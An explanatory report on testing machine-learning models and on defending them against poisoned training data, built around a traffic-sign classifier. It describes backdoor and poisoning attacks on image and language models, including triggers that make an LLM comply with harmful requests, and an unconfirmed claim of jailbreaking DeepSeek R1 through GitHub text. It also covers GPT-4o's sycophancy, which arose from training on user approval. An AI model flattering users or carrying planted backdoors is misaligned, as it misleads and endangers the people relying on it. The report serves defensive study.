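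The most common faults differed between the websites and the interviews. Online, the most common was an array of the wrong shape, with 21 cases, against five in the interviews. Interviewees most often mentioned missing preprocessing (22 times), which means failing to convert raw data into the form the network needs. They also mentioned too little training data 14 times and wrong labels 12 times, but those two faults together appeared only once online. The likely reason is that a wrongly shaped array usually crashes the program and gives the programmer an error message to post, while a wrong label produces no error message.

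These counts therefore reflect what people ask about or remember, not failure rates. They also leave out ordinary programming errors. When Humbatova and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 fixes from deep-learning projects, 97 were not specific to deep learning, so conventional code review and testing can still catch many faults.

Another 21 developers then said which categories they had met. Those who had met a category also rated how severe it was and how much effort it took to find and fix. These are some of the answers:

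| Category | Had met it | Called it critical | Called the effort high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 95% | 61% | 78% |
| Preprocessing | 86% | 28% | 33% |
| Training process | 68% | 46% | 54% |
| Wrong array shape | 67% | 21% | 0% |
| Loss function | 65% | 31% | 31% |
| Validation and testing | 60% | 25% | 33% |
| Missing, redundant or wrong layer | 24% | 0% | 0% |

With so few respondents, small differences mean nothing, but the gap between training data and array shapes is too wide to dismiss.

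### The wrong objective

The loss function determines what training rewards, so a careless choice can spoil a model before anyone collects a photograph. If stop signs make up 1% of the supplier's photographs, a classifier that never answers "stop" can still be 99% accurate. A plain average loss gives the same penalty for mistaking "stop" for "speed limit 80" as for mistaking "speed limit 70" for "speed limit 80", although only the first error sends a car through a junction without stopping. The supplier can weight the loss towards dangerous errors, and the carmaker can ask for a table showing which signs the model confuses with each other instead of a single accuracy figure.

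Objectives are harder to get right when the goal is a good conversation. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and people may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that does them no good.

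OpenAI's standard evaluations missed the fault, as did a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it released the update. Users then complained, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. A test can expose a wrong objective only if it measures something other than that objective. The user trial was a weak check because, like the faulty training signal, it largely measured whether people liked the answers.

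### Labels and leakage

A supplier can look for bad labels by having two people independently label the same sample of photographs and then examining the disagreements. This finds slips but not a confusion that both labellers share. To find that, someone has to compare the labels with the official list of signs.

Leakage is a fault in the evaluation, in which information about the test examples gets into training and makes the test score too high. Suppose the supplier filmed each sign from a moving car, kept 20 frames per sign, and put a random fifth of all the frames in the test set. For any test frame, the chance that none of the other 19 frames of that sign went into training is

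0.2¹⁹ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁴

Almost every test photograph then has a near-duplicate in the training set, and a model that has memorised individual signs will score as well as one that has learned to read them. Splitting the data by sign, or better still by town, solves this by keeping any sign from appearing in both sets. Ashmore and colleagues want developers to produce the verification data independently of the training data, and suggest that it may include examples chosen to test a particular point.

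### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no reliable connection with it elsewhere. The houses behind the stop signs are one. To find it, the supplier can divide the test photographs according to the suspected feature and compare the error rates. Say that of 1,000 stop signs, 900 have houses behind them and 100 do not:

| Stop signs in the test set | Photographs | Errors | Accuracy |
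|---|---|---|---|
| With houses | 900 | 18 | 98% |
| Without houses | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 38 | 96.2% |

The problem is hard to see in the overall figure because photographs without houses are rare in both the training and test sets. The comparison is simple, but a supplier can find the shortcut this way only if somebody has already suspected houses and recorded which photographs contain them.

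### Underspecification

Houses and the sign's shape might predict "stop" equally well in the training data. Nothing in the data then favors the shape, and which of the two the model uses may depend on the random seed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source.

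Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 a day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first, and under 5% in the second.

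D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the seed. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not usefully predict how it would compare with the others on the pixelated ones. Some other disturbances produced much less variation between models, such as a standard deviation of 0.3 points for changes in brightness. The fall from 76% to 20% affects all 50 models and is far larger than the differences between them, so anyone deploying one should worry about the fall first.

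Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease, identical except for the random starting point of their final training, also varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. A similar comparison of skin-condition models across skin types was less conclusive because chance could explain most of the extra variation.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict built into the data. In their example of such a conflict, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so the most accurate model for those data had to use them, and retraining with a new seed would not have helped. When a pipeline is underspecified, some of the models it could produce are fine, but it is hard to tell which.

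A supplier can test for this by training several models with different seeds and comparing them on photographs taken in new towns, in snow or with another camera. If the results vary widely, the ordinary test does not show how the model will behave in those conditions. The carmaker should also insist that the supplier run these tests on the exact weights it delivers, because good results for last year's model may not hold for one retrained with the same code and data.

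### Natural Trojans

An attacker who discovers a shortcut can use it without altering the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could make the classifier mistake a base for a school by building a pitch there. The work is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that asked teams to tell backdoored models from clean ones. It calls accidental weaknesses like this one "natural Trojans" or, in the technical chapters, "natural vulnerabilities".

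Over 12 rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7%, were each wrongly flagged or not cleared by at least half of the teams. These models were more likely than other clean models to have had strong adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately disturbed inputs. In some rounds, many of them also shared a data set. Neither pattern held in every round, and the detectors correctly handled many models with the same characteristics. A false alarm also does not prove that a model has an exploitable weakness.

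Reese and colleagues directly attacked models that classify traffic signs. For each model, they searched for a patch that would make it misread a sign, and measured the attack success rate. Large patches worked well on both clean and backdoored models. Small patches, which covered 5% to 15% of the sign, as the planted triggers did, were more informative. Some worked more than 80% of the time on backdoored models, often because the search had happened to find the backdoor. Where the original sign type had a planted trigger, 73% of these very successful patches produced the same wrong answer as the trigger. When patches that overlapped with planted triggers were excluded, success rates were similar on clean and backdoored models, and no small patch on the sign exceeded 80%, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

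Plain black squares, random noise and unfamiliar signs did much worse than the optimised patches. Covering part of the sign therefore does not fully explain the result, and the clean models had weaknesses that an attacker could search for.

Reese and colleagues say in their summary that natural Trojans blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one, but their experiment supports a more modest claim. They conclude from it that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack" and that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the programme's scores. But the programme had built its triggers to be reliable, and a real attacker might accept one that works 60% of the time. A carmaker that found a patch that worked that often could not tell from the success rate whether somebody had planted it. The danger on the road would be the same either way, but the carmaker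 would want to know whether to ask the supplier for better data or call in investigators.

Reese and colleagues also proposed a score for shortcuts in clean models. It compares the error rates p and p′ in two groups of n and n′ images of the same class:

S = (p − p′) / √( p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

Here p* is the error rate of the two groups combined. The error rate is p = 0.20 for stop signs without houses and p′ = 0.02 for those with houses. With p* = 0.038, this gives S ≈ 8.9. If the houses made no difference, a value above about 2 or below about −2 would be unusual.

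They applied the score to a satellite-image classifier that was 67% accurate. For military facilities, the score comparing images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock with all others was −14.3. A score that far from zero is unlikely to be due to chance, even though they tried many time windows and reported the most extreme. But the score grows with the number of images, so it measures how certain a difference is, not how much it matters. It also does not prove that the hour causes the errors, since satellites may photograph different places at different times of day. They did not test whether models with high scores set off more false alarms, but left that for later work.

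The chapter "Natural Trojans For Large Language Models" examines how deliberately poisoned language models distribute their attention over the words of a prompt, partly by comparing them with a clean model. Despite the title, none of the chapter's three stated objectives is to find an accidental trigger in a clean model. It reports finding very little earlier work on the subject.

### Metamorphic testing

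In metamorphic testing, the tester picks a change to the input, states how the answer should respond, runs the model on both versions and counts the violations. For the sign classifier, the tester could cut a sign out of a photograph of a town and paste it onto an open road. The answer should stay the same:

f(sign in town) = f(same sign on open road)

If the answer changes for 90 of 500 pairs, the model depends on the background in at least some cases, and the tester has learned this without labelling any photographs.

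However, the stated relation has to be true. Mirroring an image, for example, turns "keep left" into "keep right", so the correct label changes. Pasting can also leave visible edges, so the tester should check some violations by eye, or paste the sign back onto another town scene for comparison. A model that labels a sign "speed limit 80" against every background passes the test even if the label is wrong.

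D'Amour and colleagues used this kind of test, which they call a contrastive evaluation, on BERT, a language model from Google. They trained it further to score how similar two sentences are, and then calculated

sim(woman, doctor) − sim(man, doctor)

Each word here stands for a short sentence, such as "a doctor is walking", and the sentences differ only in that word. A model that does not associate the profession with either gender should give about zero. The researchers repeated this for many professions and 100 versions of the model that differed only in their random seeds. The versions did about equally well on the standard test, where their scores correlated with human judgements at 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between the gender difference and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. The contrastive test revealed both a shortcut and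 large differences in how much the models relied on it, which the standard test missed.

### Training code that runs and computes the wrong thing

Humbatova and colleagues interviewed someone who had loaded images with the colour channels in the wrong position in the array. "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did", the interviewee said of the program. Training can partly compensate for such mistakes, so the only symptom may be a model that performs somewhat worse than it should. This is hard to notice because nobody knows how well the model would have performed without the mistake.

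Several quick checks can reveal faults. The developer can display a few images exactly as the network receives them, which would probably have exposed the error in the colour channels. If a network with 40 possible answers starts by giving each the same probability, its initial loss should be −ln(1/40) ≈ 3.69 under the usual loss function. A very different value suggests an error in the loss or the labels. The developer can also train the network on just 20 photographs, which a large network should be able to memorise. If the loss does not fall almost to zero, the model or training code probably has a fault.

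Another check compares the slope that the code calculates with one measured directly. For a model with a single weight w and the loss ℓ = (wx − y)², where x = 2, y = 1 and w = 1, the correct slope is 2(wx − y)x = 4. Raising w to 1.01 gives a loss of 1.0404 and lowering it to 0.99 gives 0.9604, so the measured slope is 0.08/0.02 = 4. Code that left out the final x would return 2. The loss would still fall during training because the slope has the right sign, but with several examples the weight would generally settle at the wrong value.

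This check covers only the values somebody tries. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam et al., 2017) replaces it with a proof. The developer first states a theorem that defines correctness for the program, such as that the code returns the true slope for every w, x and y. The developer then writes the program, tries to prove the theorem with software that checks each step, and corrects the program where the proof fails. With the missing x, the developer would get stuck trying to prove that 2(wx − y) equals 2(wx − y)x, and comparing the two sides would reveal the missing factor. Another program can then check the finished proof.

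Selsam and colleagues present this as a way to find implementation errors without relying on tests. It is stronger than any test for those errors, but it cannot find other kinds of fault. A model trained by a program with a perfect proof will still learn to use the houses, because the theorem covers the slope of the loss, not whether low loss means the model is reading signs. They acknowledge that proving such properties of large programs that use randomness is a new goal with many new difficulties.

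A supplier can test how good its checks are by inserting faults on purpose and counting how many the checks catch, a technique known as mutation testing. Humbatova and colleagues found that existing tools for this could imitate only 6 of the 92 fault types in their catalogue. Collections of real faults have gaps too. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) uses a selection of 25 faults from one collection, defect4ML, sorted into the same categories. Seven are badly chosen training settings and five are wrong activation functions, the simple functions applied to each neuron. None concerns the quality of the training data, which the surveyed developers considered the worst problem.

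### Serving faults and differential testing

A model with the right weights can still give wrong answers if the software that runs it has a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that affected Claude, the company's family of language models, between August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.

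The third fault was in the compiler that translates code into instructions for Google's TPU chips. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and Anthropic's code used a fast approximate method to find the most probable ones. On TPUs this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain settings. A workaround that engineers added in December 2024 had been hiding the fault. They added it because the most probable word sometimes vanished, which they traced to steps that used different numerical precision. As a simplified example, 0.401 rounds to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format that Anthropic used. If one step finds a highest probability of 0.401 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the next keeps only words whose 16-bit probability is at least 0.401, the most probable word is lost. In August 2025 the engineers fixed the precision problem and removed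 the workaround, which exposed the compiler fault.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups missed all this. The company says that its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A rough calculation shows that a benchmark could have revealed little at first. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of 1,000 questions right. Even if all of the 0.8% of requests that were misdirected had failed, the score would have dropped by 0.7 points, less than the test's random error of about 0.95 points. User reports prompted the investigation, though Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual complaints. Its privacy rules, which limit engineers' access to conversations, slowed the diagnosis.

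Differential testing is better suited to faults like the third. The tester runs two implementations of the same calculation on the same input and compares the results, which removes most of the noise in a benchmark. Anthropic's engineers reduced the compiler fault to a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs. The comparison helped to locate a fault that users had already noticed. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method for finding the most probable words, added tests for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

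The comparison needs a tolerance, because two correct implementations may round differently. It also needs inputs and settings like those in real use, because the TPU fault appeared or disappeared depending on apparently unrelated details, including whether debugging tools were on. The carmaker could store the supplier's scores for 10,000 photographs, run the same photographs through the car's own computer after every software update, and investigate any difference larger than rounding can explain.

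## Poisoned training data and how it is screened

An attacker can create a shortcut, like the houses behind the stop signs, by adding a pattern to the training set. The attacker can choose a pattern that almost never appears in ordinary photographs, so that the shortcut does not show up in the test results.

### How a few examples become a rule

A much simplified classifier that chooses between "stop" and "speed limit 80" is enough to show the mechanism. It adds up the evidence from ordinary features of the picture and then adds v·s, where s is 1 if there is a yellow sticker and 0 if there isn't. The weight v starts at zero. The classifier converts the total into a probability p that the sign is "speed limit 80". Under the usual loss, a stickered image with that label, in a batch of b images and with step size η, changes v by

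(η/b) · (1 − p) · s

An image without a sticker has s = 0 and does not change v. In one pass through the data, k poisoned images can raise v by up to ηk/b, and the clean images never lower it, however many there are. The increases become small only as p approaches 1, and by then the model has learned the false rule.

Real networks are more complicated, because the weights that respond to stickers also have other functions. But the toy model suggests why poison has to be consistent, since stickered images with the correct label would push v in the opposite direction. It also suggests that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the data.

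Attackers poison training data for several purposes. An attacker who only wants to make a classifier worse can submit many wrongly labelled photographs. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and consider it fairly easy to detect, because performance drops. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer only for particular inputs, such as the stop sign at one junction. This attack needs no sticker on the sign, but it doesn't work at other junctions. A backdoor works on any stop sign that has the trigger, such as a sticker, attached to it.

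A reviewer may notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, so clean-label poisoning uses only correct labels. In one form, the attacker slightly alters a photograph of a real speed-limit sign until the network represents it internally much like a particular stop sign. Training on the altered photograph teaches the network to classify that stop sign as a speed limit too. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a defence that compares each example with its nearest neighbours, the examples that the network represents most similarly. A speed-limit photograph whose neighbours are stop signs is suspicious, even if a person can see nothing wrong with it.

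### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) began the research on backdoors in deep neural networks with *BadNets*. They used 8,612 images of American roads and a network that sorted signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, and labelled the copies as speed limits. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

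The averages don't show that accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb. A buyer who knew how accurate a clean model is on each type of sign might have noticed the drop, but this is not a dependable warning. In a similar experiment on handwritten digits, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the whole training process, as the carmaker's supplier does. They had to adjust the training settings for some of the digit attacks. An attacker who can only contribute data has less control over training and may be able to contribute only a little.

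### How much poison an attacker needs

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) needed 250 poisoned images, or 5% of one class, to make a network trained on CIFAR-10 misclassify about 90% of test images containing the trigger. Researchers have often reported poison as a percentage of the training data, which makes large models seem hard to attack. If 0.1% of the training text had to be poisoned, an attacker would need 260 million tokens to poison a model trained on 260 billion.

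*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration that included Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. They trained 72 models in total, with three seeds for each combination and some variation in the amount of clean text.

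Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. Success was measured by the rise in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would be choosing between at each step and is high for gibberish. A rise of 50 counted as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

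A reviewer who reads samples of the training data is very unlikely to find the 250 poisoned documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean documents were about as long, the largest training set contained some 155 million documents, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document.

The pattern held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, on data that included poisoned examples meant to make it switch from English to German. The attack worked about equally well when 0.1% to 5% of the data was poisoned, provided the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained it further on a smaller, more specific data set) to comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data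 from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Banerjee and Aarne take the 250-document result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. This goes further than the experiments, in which the largest model had 13 billion weights, but Banerjee and Aarne also cite a comparison of 24 models in which larger models learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poison more quickly than smaller ones. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. They did not test whether a backdoor planted at this stage survives the safety training that follows, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor in Pythia.

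### A proof that one example can be enough

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that under certain conditions a single example is enough. Their simplest case is a linear classifier, which gives each input x a score f·x, the sum of its features multiplied by the weights f. It answers 1 if the score is zero or more and −1 otherwise. Training minimises

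½‖f‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y f·x)

The second term penalises every example that does not score at least 1 on the correct side. At the minimum, f is a weighted sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label. Every penalised example has weight C, which is the maximum weight.

The attacker adds one example of length r, with label 1, in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to most data. So assume that the cosine of its angle with each of the n clean examples is between −τ and τ for some small τ, and that no clean example is longer than R. If training left the poisoned example penalised, its score would be at least

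C·r² − C·n·τ·R·r

For a large enough r this is more than 1, but then the example would not be penalised, which is a contradiction. The trained model must therefore give the poisoned example a score of at least 1. If clean inputs never score below −B, adding B times the poisoned example to any of them brings the score to at least −B + B = 0, and the model answers 1.

The attacker has to know n, R, C, B and the learning algorithm, but none of the clean examples. For ReLU networks, the proof also requires a bound on how quickly the output can change near the poisoned example.

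The requirement that r exceed n·τ·R is demanding. With 10,000 clean examples and τ = 0.05, the poisoned example must be more than 500 times the length limit for clean ones. A supplier that rejects inputs outside the normal range would discard it, and no ordinary photograph has pixel values that large. Peinemann and colleagues report that much shorter examples worked in experiments, including some on CIFAR-10, but they say they did not study whether a defender could detect them. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that one example in a million is harmless, but it does not show that one example can get past basic checks.

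### How outsiders reach training sets

Developers of large models take much of their data from the public web. Some publishers of image collections distribute only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a domain on the list expires and someone else registers it, the new owner can serve different pictures from the ones the publisher saw. Checksums published with the list would reveal the swap.

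Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and developers train on copies of it. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection of training text, which is far more than 250 documents. The estimate describes what an attacker could do, not poison that anyone found. Contractors who write examples for fine-tuning could also introduce poison, though researchers have studied this route less.

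The best-known claim of a real attack involves public code repositories. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in GitHub repositories. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, then trained its R1 model on them, and users could bypass the model's safety restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne state this as fact, but they cite only an account that Pliny co-wrote.

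To confirm the story, someone would have to show that the text was in R1's training data, which probably only DeepSeek could do, and that it caused the behaviour, ideally by comparing R1 with a version trained without it. A prompt that defeats R1's restrictions might have worked without the text, and a chatbot that searches the web could have retrieved the text while answering. The story is plausible because some backdoors need very little poisoned data, but it is still an unconfirmed claim by the person who says he did it.

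### Spectral signatures

A supplier that still has the training set can search it for poison. Two well-known methods begin by training a network on the suspect data, because training amplifies the trigger. A network that has learned the false rule relies on a strong internal signal for the sticker, so images with the sticker resemble one another more in the network's internal representations than in their raw pixels. Tran and colleagues also tried their method on the raw pixels and could not detect the poison.

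Their procedure, spectral signatures, has six steps:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each class, record the network's representation h of every example, meaning the values in one of its later layers.
3. Centre the representations by subtracting the class average h̄ from each.
4. Find the direction v along which they now vary most, known as the top singular vector.
5. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction, ((h − h̄)·v)².
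6. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the supplier thinks an attacker could have planted, and retrain from scratch.

Say that clean images of "speed limit 80" have a variance of 1 in most directions, but 3 in the direction that separates day from night. The stickered images lie 10 units away in some other direction. If their share of the class is ε, the variance in that direction is 1 + ε(1 − ε)·10²:

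| Share of poison in the class | Variance, sticker direction | Variance, day–night direction | What step 4 finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.75 | 3 | The sticker |
| 1% | 1.99 | 3 | Day and night |
| 0.1% | 1.10 | 3 | Day and night |

With 5% poison, clean images score 1.25 on average and poisoned images 91.25, so the two are easy to tell apart. With 1% poison, the supplier would discard mostly clean images and keep most of the poisoned ones.

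Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned fraction of the data and σ² is a limit on the variance of either group in any direction. This threshold is a distance of about 11σ for 5% poison and 77σ for 0.1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the method works at about 6σ in the first row of the table.

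On CIFAR-10, the poison raised the largest singular value by 35% in one experiment and by 85% in another. Networks retrained after the removal step misclassified triggered images at a rate within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data.

Results for program code are less consistent. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, poisoned models that summarise code, using three kinds of trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. They tried 28 versions of the spectral signatures method on each attack, some with up to 50 directions instead of one. (In the table above, a second direction would be enough to catch the sticker at 1%.) In two-thirds of the attacks, other settings worked better than the customary ones, and the best settings lowered the attack success rate by a further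 42 percentage points on average. In one attack with 5% poison, the success rate stayed at 100% under the customary settings and fell to 4.3% under better ones.

No version was best against every attack. Unlike Le and colleagues, who planted the poison themselves, a supplier does not know the trigger or the amount of poison, which makes it much harder to choose the settings. Le and colleagues also found that the share of poison removed was a poor guide to whether the backdoor survived, which makes sense if a few remaining poisoned examples can be enough to create it. Every version discarded 10% or 15% of the data, so at a poisoning rate of 1% a supplier would lose at least nine clean examples for each poisoned one.

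The difficulty is more basic in the first stage of training a language model, because the text has no class labels to group it by and 0.00016% is far below any of the rates in these experiments.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) start from a similar idea in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. A poisoned network gives the same answer for a speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker, but for different reasons. For the stickered stop sign, it responds to the sign's features together with the sticker, and the values in its last hidden layer should reflect this. The researchers record those values for all the training data, group them by class and reduce them to fewer dimensions. They then split each class into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping nearby points.

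The algorithm returns two clusters even if the class is clean, so the supplier has to work out whether the split is a sign of poisoning. A very small cluster is suspicious, because clean classes in these experiments tended to split about evenly. The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are, from around 0 when they overlap to 1 when they are far apart. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as suspicious if its score is above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

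A check that takes more computation is to train a new network without one cluster, then use it to classify the omitted images. Suppose all 300 images in the cluster are labelled "speed limit", and the new network classifies 12 of them as speed limits and 280 as stop signs. The ratio 12/280 is about 0.04, well below the default threshold of 1, so the cluster is considered poisoned. Accidental labelling mistakes would produce the same result, so someone should look at the images. In an experiment with traffic signs, a mosaic of the suspicious cluster showed stop signs with Post-it notes on them.

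Chen and colleagues report that poisoned data landed in a separate cluster more than 99% of the time. However, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* notes that clustering separates poisoned from clean data poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), silhouette scores for sets of images with and without triggers overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than sets with triggers. But nobody had planted those triggers, so this is weaker evidence about deliberate poisoning.

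Rare poison is a more serious problem. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) mixed 20 poisoned files, or 140 for one type of attack, into 80,000 clean Python files. In the set of attacks they used to test k-means, it missed 67% to 91% of the poisoned files.

### Filtering by source

A supplier can also screen data by origin. It might accept photographs only from its own drivers, limit how many examples any one contributor can provide, or hold back data from new sources until someone has checked it. These rules do not depend on what the poison looks like, so they can stop even clean-label poison. They fail if the attacker is inside a trusted source, for example as a labeller, a Wikipedia editor or the new owner of an expired domain. A limit per contributor helps only if one person cannot pose as several. Developers of language models need so much text that they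 can hardly take it only from people they know.

Filters that inspect content can miss poison. Banerjee and Aarne describe a scenario in which attackers work out a developer's filtering rules and write poison that passes them. Souly and colleagues mention an experiment in which a language model learned responses to particular prompts although neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the training text, so a search for them would have found nothing. A certificate against poisoning is a proof that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change an answer, so the poison doesn't have to be recognised. The carmaker never received the training set, so it can't screen the data and would have to examine the weights instead.

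### Tracing poison after an incident

If screening fails and a user reports a bad answer, the supplier can try to trace the answer back to the poisoned training files. Gao and colleagues developed CodeTracer, which does this for models that complete program code. A language model, GPT-4.1 in most of the tests, uses the reported prompt and completion to write a structured description of the unsafe behaviour. A second model compares the unsafe code with each function in the training files and selects the 500 most similar files. The language model then checks each of these files for the same unsafe behaviour.

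The researchers tested CodeTracer on eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability, such as code that connects to a website without verifying its identity. It missed 0% to 3% of the poisoned files and wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean ones. They report the false-positive rate as 0.00, which is correct after rounding but flattering. The rate could not have exceeded about 0.6%, because the language model sees only 500 files. For the attacks that used 20 poisoned files, most of the flagged files were clean. At best about 20 out of 45 were poisoned, and at worst about 20 out of 92.

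Mistakenly removing a few dozen clean files out of 80,000 does little harm when the aim is to repair the model. Removing the flagged files reduced attack success rates, which had ranged from 17% to 89%, to 3% or less. The mistakes would matter a great deal if the supplier used the list of flagged files to accuse the people who wrote them.

CodeTracer finds files that resemble the reported behaviour, but those files did not necessarily cause it. Some of the clean files it flagged may contain the same bad practice. Gao and colleagues assume that the model was clean before fine-tuning, so CodeTracer would not find the source of a backdoor from an earlier stage. They also assume that users report honestly, and they recommend human review because an attacker could invent an incident to discredit someone else's files. They tested CodeTracer against two attacks designed to defeat it. It missed 5%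 of the poisoned files when the attack padded the malicious functions with irrelevant code, and 2% when the attack added misleading comments. CodeTracer needs a reported failure to start from, so it offers no protection against a backdoor that nobody has triggered or noticed.

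## Proofs that a limited amount of poison cannot change the output

Spectral signatures, clustering and content filters all look for something that poisoned examples tend to have in common, so they promise nothing about poison that lacks it. A supplier can instead train the classifier so that a small amount of poison cannot matter. The guarantee covers one input at a time: for this photograph, no addition or removal of up to r training examples changes the answer. If F_D(x) is the answer that a classifier trained on the data set D gives to the photograph x, then

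F_D′(x) = F_D(x) for every D′ that differs from D by at most r additions and removals

D is the data set the supplier has, which may already contain poison. If attackers added no more than r examples, the clean data set is one of the D′, and the classifier gives the answer it would have given without them. Unlike the proofs of local robustness described earlier, which cover changes to the photograph given to a fixed network, this proof covers changes to the training set while the photograph stays the same.

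### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives the simplest construction. The supplier splits the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and classifies every photograph by a vote of the k models.

A hash function, a fixed rule for turning a file into a number, determines which part an example goes into. Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values of the image and take the remainder after dividing by k. The rule must depend only on the example itself. If the supplier instead assigned photographs to the parts in turn, one photograph inserted at the start would shift all the later ones into different parts and could change every model. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

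With these precautions, adding or removing one example changes the contents of only one part. The other k − 1 models stay exactly the same, so at most one vote changes. The proof assumes the worst case for the affected model, in which a single poisoned example lets the attacker choose its answer.

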